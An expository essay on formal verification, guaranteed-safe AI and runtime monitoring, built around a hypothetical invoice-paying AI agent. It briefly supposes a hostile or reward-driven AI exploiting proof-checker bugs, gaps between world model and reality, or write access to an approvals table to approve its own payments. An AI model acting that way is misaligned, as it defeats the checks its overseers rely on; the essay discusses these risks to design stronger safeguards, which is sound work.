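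Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving one of its parts correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler, as one of the first major successes in large-scale software verification. CompCert's developers proved it correct with Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that lets people write formal proofs and checks every step.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert on random programs for about six years of processor time. They found none of the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. The errors they did find were in parts the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because the mathematical description of the processor omitted that limit.

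Engineers sometimes replace one trusted part with a simpler one. SampCert, a library that Amazon uses in a commercial product, adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. Its developers wrote their proofs in another proof assistant, Lean, and built a custom tool to turn the proved code into a running program. The trusted base therefore includes that tool but not Lean's compiler (Lean, 2026).

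Ordinary testing is often the evidence that a formal model matches the running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes two programs that do the same checking job. The slow one is written in Lean and backed by a proof, while the fast one is written in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test case. Anthropic warns that the research paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match, and that somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out.

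### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs could not do for software what proofs do for mathematics. Mathematicians often publish proofs that contain mistakes. They said a theorem becomes credible because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they saw little reason for the programmer to believe it.

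The usual reply is that people can examine the checker instead of the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Thousands of people rely on the same kernel and some try to break it, so it goes through much the same social process De Millo and his co-authors described.

Mathematicians now face a version of their scenario. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich contrasts this proof with a paper, which should give readers a deep understanding of why a result is true. He says he does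 not yet understand the new proof, but thinks an argument that satisfied the computer would very probably satisfy him.

De Millo and his co-authors were right that a checked proof can leave people without understanding, but this matters more to mathematicians than to a company that uses software to pay its bills. The company mainly needs to know that the software never pays a bill twice, not to have an elegant explanation of why.

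The company has a disadvantage, though, because the payment software's specification is new and perhaps only three people have read it, whereas mathematicians have had since 1859 to agree on how to state the Riemann Hypothesis. The kernel cannot check whether the specification is the right one. De Millo and his co-authors also worried about this, because they expected the specifications of real software to be about as long and messy as the software.

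### Programs and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A program can be a mathematical object or something that causes a physical machine to act. A proof can establish with certainty what the program does on an abstract machine that obeys its definition perfectly, but only observation can provide evidence that a particular computer behaves like that abstract machine.

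Ten computer scientists replied with a furious letter to *Communications of the ACM*, accusing its editors of publishing an ill-informed and dangerous article. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They argued that specialists understood the limits of verification but that its public image did not reflect them. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise compared verification to the rest of applied mathematics, where people always reason about a model and rely on other evidence that the model fits reality.

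A formal proof of software relies on a model of the hardware, just as a bridge-builder's calculations rely on a model of steel. In practice, the proof's value depends on how good the evidence for that model is. For a common processor the evidence is very good, because billions of copies run every day. A hardware fault such as a flipped bit would harm unproved software just as much as proved software.

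### When the checker is wrong

A checker can replace human readers only if it is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of something false. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept such proofs.

The best known case involved the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement as a theorem. The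 developers released a fix one hour after his report.

According to the release note from Lean (2026), the error arose because the kernel handled certain data types incompletely, which let part of a proof bypass the type checker. The bug also defeated comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that an independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the false proof. Nanoda had a different bug from the first checker, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends cross-checking on the grounds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That argument is good for accidental errors, but weaker when a person, or an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof, is searching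 for anything that both checkers will accept.

A checker can mislead people even when its kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up strings.

AI tools helped find some of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find another kernel bug, which Lean (2026) fixed on July 22, and Trail of Bits found the string error while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Developers can rerun every old proof through a repaired checker, which is much easier than asking mathematicians to reread their libraries, so I would worry more about the specification.

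### What proof used to cost

For decades, the amount of work required was a bigger obstacle to formal proof of software than philosophical objections. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls the rest of the system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its C code does what a formal description requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long, the proof was 200,000 lines long, and the work took about 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and about two lines of C per person per working day.

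Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then exposed another 144. But few companies would spend 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code, and a large application has millions.

Language models changed this because a proof's author does not have to be reliable. If a model writes an invalid step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The model therefore does not have to be trusted, as long as the checker is sound and people have examined the specification. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a human "project manager" for the whole job.

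The figures since then come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof that every transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees when they are due. The proof took people four weeks of work in July 2025, and the company guesses that AI agents would now cut this to less than one. Theorem, a company that builds AI for verification, translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort. It estimates that translating them by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

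### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with Theorem, covers the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It is the largest application of formal proof to everyday software so far.

The work started from fuzz tests. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software, using small test programs that each pass a string of bytes to a library. Every such test program, or entry point, already contains a simple specification, which is that no input should cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the team turned 239 of them into theorems of roughly this form:

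for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally on x, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote a proof for each entry point, and Rocq's kernel checked it against the theorem. Where the code had a bug, the theorem was false, so Claude repaired the code and proved the theorem for the repaired version.

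RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives the total length of Anthropic's proofs as about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical case. The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the seL4 theorem is much stronger. It covers what the software should do, while Anthropic's theorems mostly establish that the software doesn't crash.

The attempt exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. In one library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, with more than 2 GB of memory available. Fuzzers tend to use short inputs, which run faster, so they could easily miss this bug. Other bugs included a flaw in the widely used XML parser libexpat and a logic error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

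The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. Proving things about compiled code means the compiler does not have to be trusted, but it also ties each proof to one compiled program. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so the proofs do not cover the compiled programs they run. The 239 entry points include only those with successful proofs. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for others that it could not prove, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

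### The difficulty moves to the specification

Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, which spared them from writing 239 specifications from scratch. The rule that a program should not crash applies to almost all software, so using it requires little knowledge of what a program is for. The rule is also weak, since an image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy it, as would payment software that paid each invoice ten times.

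Any stronger guarantee requires somebody to decide what the software should do. The main reservation Metz raises about the new verification companies in *Cyber Defence* is that people must write formal specifications before an AI system can prove anything, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. *Formal verification*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that coding agents make proofs less work to produce but that teams still have to review the specifications themselves.

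An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a specification helps in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. One method asked the model for informal correctness proofs, which no proof kernel checks. This method found eight of the bugs when the model had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Supplying the rules also raised the number of bugs the model found by ordinary code review from 11 to 20.

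The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated, which also hinted at where to look. A company writing a specification does not know in advance which rule will matter. Still, the model inferred enough from the code alone to find eight to 11 bugs, so AI can help with specifications too, though it cannot infer from the code a requirement that only a manager knows.

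Even a good specification may cover only part of a system. In October 2025, two companies announced a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the project had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A customer who heard only that the product was "formally verified" could easily have assumed that the proofs covered more of it.

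### Proving R1 and R2

The company can realistically prove R1 and R2 for its payment code. For R1, write pay(i, m) for a payment of m pounds on invoice i, and approve(i, m) for a manager's recorded approval of that amount. The specification is then

pay(i, m) and m > 500 ⇒ approve(i, m) occurred earlier.

Because the approval includes m, an approval for £640 cannot cover a payment of £6,400. The proof has to show that, on every path to the instruction that sends money, the code first compares m with 500 and, if m is larger, finds a matching approval. This property holds for any request the agent makes, so the proof does not need to mention the language model.

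The theorem assumes that only managers can record approvals. If the agent can write to the database table that stores them, it can approve its own payments, and the theorem will still be true. The company also has to decide whether split invoices for one job, such as two £450 bills, count together, and over what period.

R2 requires that the list of paid invoices survive crashes or that the bank refuse repeat payments. It also requires a rule for when two invoices count as the same. A proof of the code still can't guarantee R3 and R4 (pay only what the company owes), because they depend on the agent's choices and on the world outside the code.

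### The agent that wrote the proof

Suppose the language model inside the invoice agent also wrote the payment code, along with a 600,000-line proof of R1 and R2. Once the checker has accepted the proof and people have examined the specification, the company does not have to trust the model's skill or honesty as a programmer on those two points.

The proof covers a fixed program whose every instruction the checker could examine. The agent's choices come from a neural network, and nobody has proved anything comparable about it, so the proof gives no confidence in how the agent will handle invoices. The agent may accept a forged delivery note as real, ignore an honest supplier for months or ask a manager to approve a request that makes no sense.

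Even a proof about the model itself may not solve this problem. FlashProve, the system with the two checkers, produces cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Help Net Security explains that customers otherwise cannot tell whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model without telling them. The company could use such a proof to establish which model decided to pay £300 for toner, but the proof would not show that the toner never arrived.

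## Proofs about what an AI system will do in the world

Any proof about whether a supplier's toner arrived would have to include a mathematical description of deliveries, clerks and suppliers. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to produce such proofs for powerful AI systems.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, argue for proofs about what an AI system will do. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system that could do great harm, because testers may miss a failure and conditions change. For example, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles becomes a poor guide to its future safety if other drivers start to drive more aggressively.

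They compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports modelling more than it supports proof, though, because bridge engineers estimate loads and then add a generous margin.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce together:

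- The world model is an environment model that also describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

Under the definition, the specification should also express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate what could happen.

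### How a verifier would approve an action

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a village's water tank, which holds 100 cubic metres. At the start of each hour the pump can add up to 10 cubic metres, and the villagers then draw water through a pipe that can carry at most 8 an hour. Certification could go like this:

1. Engineers write the world model. If the tank holds L cubic metres, the pump adds u and the villagers draw w, the tank then holds L + u − w. The model allows any w from 0 to 8.
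2. They write the specification, which is that the tank never overflows and never fails to supply the water people try to draw.
3. The AI system proposes a value of u, by whatever means it likes.
4. The verifier checks that 8 ≤ L + u ≤ 100. If so, the tank cannot overflow even if nobody draws any water, and cannot run short even if the pipe is full all hour.
5. If the proposal fails the check, a simple backup controller takes over. It fills the tank to 8 cubic metres, or adds nothing if the tank already holds that much.

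The backup controller never needs to add more than 8 cubic metres, which is within the pump's limit, so a safe action is always available. The specification therefore holds every hour, whatever the AI system proposes.

The model allows every pattern of water use that the pipe permits, without predicting when villagers will want water. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, called nondeterminism, for modelling people. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, but a proof doesn't always need one.

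Engineers can also certify a whole policy before they deploy it. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a workflow for this that he calls a gatekeeper. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. A training process then produces a controller designed to be easy to verify. Another AI model searches for a proof about that controller, and a formally verified checker accepts or rejects the result. The theorem has the form

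for every C ∈ I, P(unsafe run, starting from C) ≤ p,

where I is a set of conditions the system might start in and p is the highest acceptable risk. The probability covers things with known odds, such as how often a valve fails. The words "for every" cover things to which nobody can assign odds, such as what a hostile person might do.

One of his sample specifications requires that

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

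Because the specification compares the AI system's actions with doing nothing, accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the system. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification even if it does nothing to stop a preventable flood.

### Degrees of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the ends of each scale and some of the levels between them.

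| Component | Lowest level | Some levels between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read; 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
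| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever; 8: such a search with a known limit on what it has missed so far; 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

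They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 6 verifier reaches them only eventually, so it is of little use when a decision is due soon.

The proof of R2 (never pay the same invoice twice) is close to level 5 on the world-model scale. It holds no matter what emails arrive, and it makes only a few assumptions, all about the bank and the company's own computers. A proof of R4 (pay only what the company truly owes) can't reach that level, because in some possible worlds every delivery note is a forgery.

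A world model may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the consequences. Suppose a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps relative to the model. Suppose also that at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The model is then right throughout with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

and the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with at least that probability.

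For the water tank, a year is 8,760 steps. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the guarantee for the year is about 92%. If ε is 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 0.02%. The tank may still be fine, but the proof provides almost no assurance of that. Developers can get a stronger guarantee by shortening the period it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it into a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

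### Who has to understand the proof

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control a powerful AI system without understanding it. They divide the work into four jobs: discovering a useful algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They want people to remain responsible for the specification, with help from AI, and expect AI to do the rest.

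The argument depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. A small program, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at a few hundred lines of code, can check a proof that may take superhuman ability to find. A more intelligent system can find more proofs, but it can't find a valid proof of a false statement. People therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, even if the AI that found the proof is hostile.

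Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware, so that drones would not fly and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a valid proof of safety. They expect that most programs deployed this way will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network might discover how to do a task, and other tools would then turn what it learned into ordinary code.

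This argument has held up well for claims about software. Language models now write proofs that nobody reads. People found bugs in proof checkers in 2026, but developers could fix them. For claims about the world, though, people also need to understand the world model. If the engineers forgot that the fire brigade can pump water out through a hatch at the top of the tank, every certificate would pass the checker, and the tank could still run dry.

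A hostile AI makes such mistakes more dangerous. An error in the model of the tank might do no harm for years if the controller has no reason to exploit it. A hostile system would look for actions that are safe in the model but harmful in reality, and its proofs about the model would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger for specifications, where a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

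People have to understand the checker, the specification and the world model. The checker is short and the specification may be too, but a world model that includes biology or an economy would be enormous.

### What nobody can model yet

The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody has a complete set of rules for how biology works or how people behave. To prove that a strand of DNA is harmless, a verifier would need to predict what a virus made from it would do to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease may take years to develop.

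Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a proof could require a system to stay within them. But they acknowledge the "immense computational complexity" of models built on these theories. Nobody can calculate from particles how ill a virus will make someone. Biologists instead use rules they have found by experiment, and those rules have exceptions.

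A better reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. A machine could compare each order with a list, and a proof about that comparison would be ordinary software verification, though the list would offer no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it. But they also propose an AI agent that verifies whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a limit. That would need the model of disease that nobody has, so the objection is strong only against this second proposal.

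Even complete rules would not be enough without data about the initial state of the world. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this too, and suggest inferring such facts from observations and allowing generously for what remains unknown.

However, allowing for the unknown can make a verifier too strict to be useful. This is a minor problem for the water tank, because the range of possible water use is narrow and almost every sensible action is safe across all of it. But a verifier for a medical system might have to consider every patient consistent with a set of test results, including one with a rare and fatal allergy to the proposed drug. It could then reject every treatment, and a hospital would stop using the system even though its guarantee was sound.

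If engineers can prove what a system will do in the world, why do they have so few such proofs? They have formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs covered the program, not the landing. No carmaker can prove that its cars will never crash. Even the proof that no vehicle joins a convoy before there is room depends on an assumption about the radio.

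Few people designed machines with proof in mind, partly because proofs used to take years of expert work. Engineers can design a drone to be easy to verify, for example by putting a hard limit on its speed. AI is also greatly reducing the work that proofs take. It has not yet reduced the work of building world models nearly as much, and for physical systems the model is often the hard part.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the dangerous system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge of the world could also be as hard to interpret as the rest of a neural network.

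They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But it is a stronger argument for writing world models than for using the word "guaranteed".

### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas was planned for Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, put £59 million behind Dalrymple's programme, also called Safeguarded AI. The programme was to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one practical area, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials. In 2025, nine teams began work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first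 AI* (2025).

Dalrymple wanted early applications to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", which ruled out problems that scientists don't understand well or where tiny differences at the start make any forecast unreliable. He also hoped that success would persuade the world to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He estimated that countries might agree if making unrestricted AI safe took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of AI's potential value in the meantime.

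In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition for a team that would have developed specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, still the programme's director, gave the speed of AI progress as the reason. He now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive soon anyway. ARIA would instead expand its tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs, and apply them to software and hardware as well as physical systems.

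ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that they were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. But AI had advanced so quickly that ARIA no longer believed developers might keep high-risk models from becoming openly available, so it moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to tools, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified components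 such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals also offered money for a team that would attack systems using AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. This is sensible because an attacker may find an assumption that the people who wrote the proof forgot they had made.

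The stated reasons for the change do not include a failed attempt to build a world model of a power grid. In one respect the change supports the original argument. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted that AI would become good at finding proofs, and Dalrymple cancelled the specialised team because he expected general models to become good enough without it.

But the change counts against the original strategy, which required the world to agree on gatekeepers in time. It also leaves the central technical claim largely untested. The cancelled phase would have applied guarantees about physical systems in practice, and formal proof already had its best results in cybersecurity. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, although the programme is due to end in late 2027. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, she suggests that the aim may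 have to shift from correctness to consistency, but a consistent model can still be wrong about how many people will fall ill.

Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. With R4, it would depend almost entirely on a single assumption.

### Proving that a company pays only what it owes

To prove R4, the world model has to include what suppliers actually deliver. Take the simplest case, in which a company buys identical boxes of toner from one supplier. Let A be the agreed price of a box, D the number of boxes that have arrived, N the number on signed delivery notes, and P the amount that the company has already paid. A payment of m pounds satisfies R4 if

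m ≤ A × D − P.

The invoice agent can't see D. It sees N, so the payment software can enforce only

m ≤ A × N − P.

The second condition implies the first if N ≤ D, meaning that the delivery notes never overstate what arrived. The proof takes one line, but it depends on that assumption. If a dishonest clerk signs for £300 of toner that nobody delivered, the software will allow the payment.

A real model would need much more, including returns, discounts, damaged goods and contracts whose meaning the two sides dispute. Building such models is feasible. ARIA funds a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. But a more detailed model would still need something like N ≤ D to connect the paperwork to the goods.

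Nondeterminism helped with the water tank because the pipe limited how much water the villagers could draw, whatever they did. Nothing similar limits what a supplier can print on an invoice or what a clerk can sign. If the model lets them do anything, N can exceed D for any order, so the verifier can approve only an agent that never pays for toner. That agent would break R3, which requires it to pay every valid invoice eventually.

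The company could accept a probability instead. Suppose it makes 5,000 payments a year, each based on a new delivery note, and the chance that a note overstates the delivery is at most 1 in 10,000, given that all the earlier notes were accurate. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ then gives a guaranteed probability of only about 61% that R4 holds for the whole year. To reach 99%, the company would need an error rate of about 1 in 500,000. An auditor would have trouble establishing a rate that low. The rate also might not last, since a dishonest supplier who learns how the agent checks invoices can start sending different ones.

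A second check at the loading bay would strengthen the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. If a clerk and an automatic scale each miss one false delivery in 1,000, they would both miss only one in a million. Even if every delivery were false, the guarantee over 5,000 payments would rise to about 99.5%. But the calculation assumes that the clerk and the scale fail independently, and a supplier who has bribed the clerk can also fool the scale by filling the boxes with bricks.

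## What a runtime monitor can decide from a record

A runtime monitor compares the invoice agent's trace with a rule. It can check R1 (no payment over £500 without recorded approval) and R2 (never pay the same invoice twice) without a world model, because it looks at what the agent has already done and doesn't need to predict what suppliers will do. Some rules are harder to check because they depend on what happens after the trace ends.

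### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by giving a monitor three possible verdicts. Let u be the trace so far and φ a rule in temporal logic. The verdict on φ is

- broken, if every infinite continuation of u violates φ;
- kept, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- not yet known, otherwise.

A monitor that can report only "broken" or "not broken" could mislead people, because it would give the same verdict on a rule the system can no longer break and a rule it may break a second later.

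Take R1 for a single payment of £640 on invoice 118. Write pay for that payment and approve for the manager's recorded approval of it. The rule is

(¬pay U approve) ∨ □¬pay,

where U means "until". In words, the agent does not pay until the manager has approved, or it never pays at all. The verdict starts as "not yet known". If the agent pays first, it becomes "broken". If the manager approves first, it becomes "kept", because no later event can break the rule for this payment.

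R1 as a whole covers every large invoice the company will ever receive. Its verdict can become "broken" but never "kept", because the agent might pay the next invoice without asking.

### Building the monitor

A program can build the monitor directly from the formula. The method of Bauer and colleagues has five steps:

1. Write down the rule φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Turn each into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads events. The first automaton accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy φ, and the second accepts exactly those that violate it.
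3. In each automaton, mark every state from which it could still accept some continuation.
4. Combine the two into one machine that reads finite traces. If the first automaton can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is "broken". If the second can no longer be in one, the verdict is "kept". Otherwise it is "not yet known".
5. Merge any states that make no difference to the verdict.

In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but this rarely matters in practice. When Bauer and colleagues tried the method on specifications from real projects, the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols. Their free program *LTL3 Tools* builds these monitors. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives the three verdicts a fuller mathematical definition,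 with every proof checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

For one invoice i, R2 is

□(pay(i) ⇒ X□¬pay(i)),

where X means "from the next step". Whenever the agent pays i, it never pays i again. The resulting machine has three states, which we can call unpaid, paid once and paid twice. A payment of i moves it one state along, and every other event leaves it where it is. The first two states give the verdict "not yet known", and the third gives "broken". The monitor runs a copy of this machine for each invoice number:

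| Event | Invoice 118 | Invoice 119 | Verdict on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unpaid | unpaid | not yet known |
| The agent pays 118 | paid once | unpaid | not yet known |
| The agent asks for approval of 119 | paid once | unpaid | not yet known |
| The agent pays 119 | paid once | paid once | not yet known |
| The agent pays 118 | paid twice | paid once | broken |
| The supplier refunds one payment | paid twice | paid once | broken |

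The refund does not change the verdict. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that once a monitor has reached "kept" or "broken", no later event can change that verdict.

The machine also has no access to the agent's reasons, so it works equally well whether a language model, a clerk or a random process chose the payments.

### Rules that no record can settle

R3 requires the agent to pay every valid invoice eventually:

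□(valid(i) ⇒ ◊pay(i)).

R3 is a liveness property, so no finite trace can refute it. No finite trace can confirm it either, because even if the record shows that the agent has paid invoice 119, another invoice may arrive and stay unpaid. The five steps still produce a monitor for R3, but it has only one state and its verdict is always "not yet known".

Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 specifications from a published survey, and 43 of the monitors had only that one state.

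Pnueli and Zaks proposed a definition in 2006 that identifies these cases. A rule is monitorable after a trace u if some finite continuation of u would produce the verdict "kept" or "broken". In the usual reading, a rule is monitorable if this is true after every finite trace, so it is always worth continuing to watch. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that Pnueli and Zaks seem to have meant something weaker, that a verdict is possible after at least one trace.

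Every safety property is monitorable in the usual sense, including R1 and R2. R3 is not monitorable in either sense.

However, a rule can be monitorable even if a monitor can't detect every way of breaking it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* considers the rule "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", which is monitorable because a failure could always happen next and break it. Likewise, the combined rule "R2 and R3" is monitorable because the agent could always pay something twice, but a double payment is the only violation a monitor can detect. If the agent stops paying anybody, the verdict stays at "not yet known", as it does for an agent that pays every invoice once and on time.

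Adding a deadline to R3 solves the problem, because a rule that requires payment within 30 days of an invoice's arrival is a safety property. *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, extends the three verdicts to rules with time limits, for traces in which every event has a timestamp. If invoice 119 arrives on 1 March and is still unpaid when the 30 days run out, the verdict on R3 becomes "broken".

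To check the new R3, the monitor needs its own clock, because a monitor that runs only when the agent acts would not detect a missed deadline if the agent had crashed. If a manager takes five weeks to approve a £640 invoice, the agent must break either R1 or R3. The company could avoid this conflict by starting the 30 days at approval, but then the monitor would not detect an agent that never requests approval.

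### Facts outside the record

A deadline does not help a monitor check R4 (pay only what the company truly owes), because waiting does not reveal whether the goods arrived. Two companies can have identical traces even though the toner arrived at only one of them.

Bollig's notes treat the general case, in which the observer sees only some of the facts at each step and may also have a model of which runs are possible. The verdict is "broken" only if the rule fails in every possible run that matches what the observer has seen. The two toner companies' runs look the same to the observer, but R4 holds in only one, so the verdict for both is "not yet known".

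The notes also give a condition for when an observer will discover a hidden fault e:

□(e ⇒ ◊K P e).

Here P means "at some point so far" and K means "the observer knows". Whenever the fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred.

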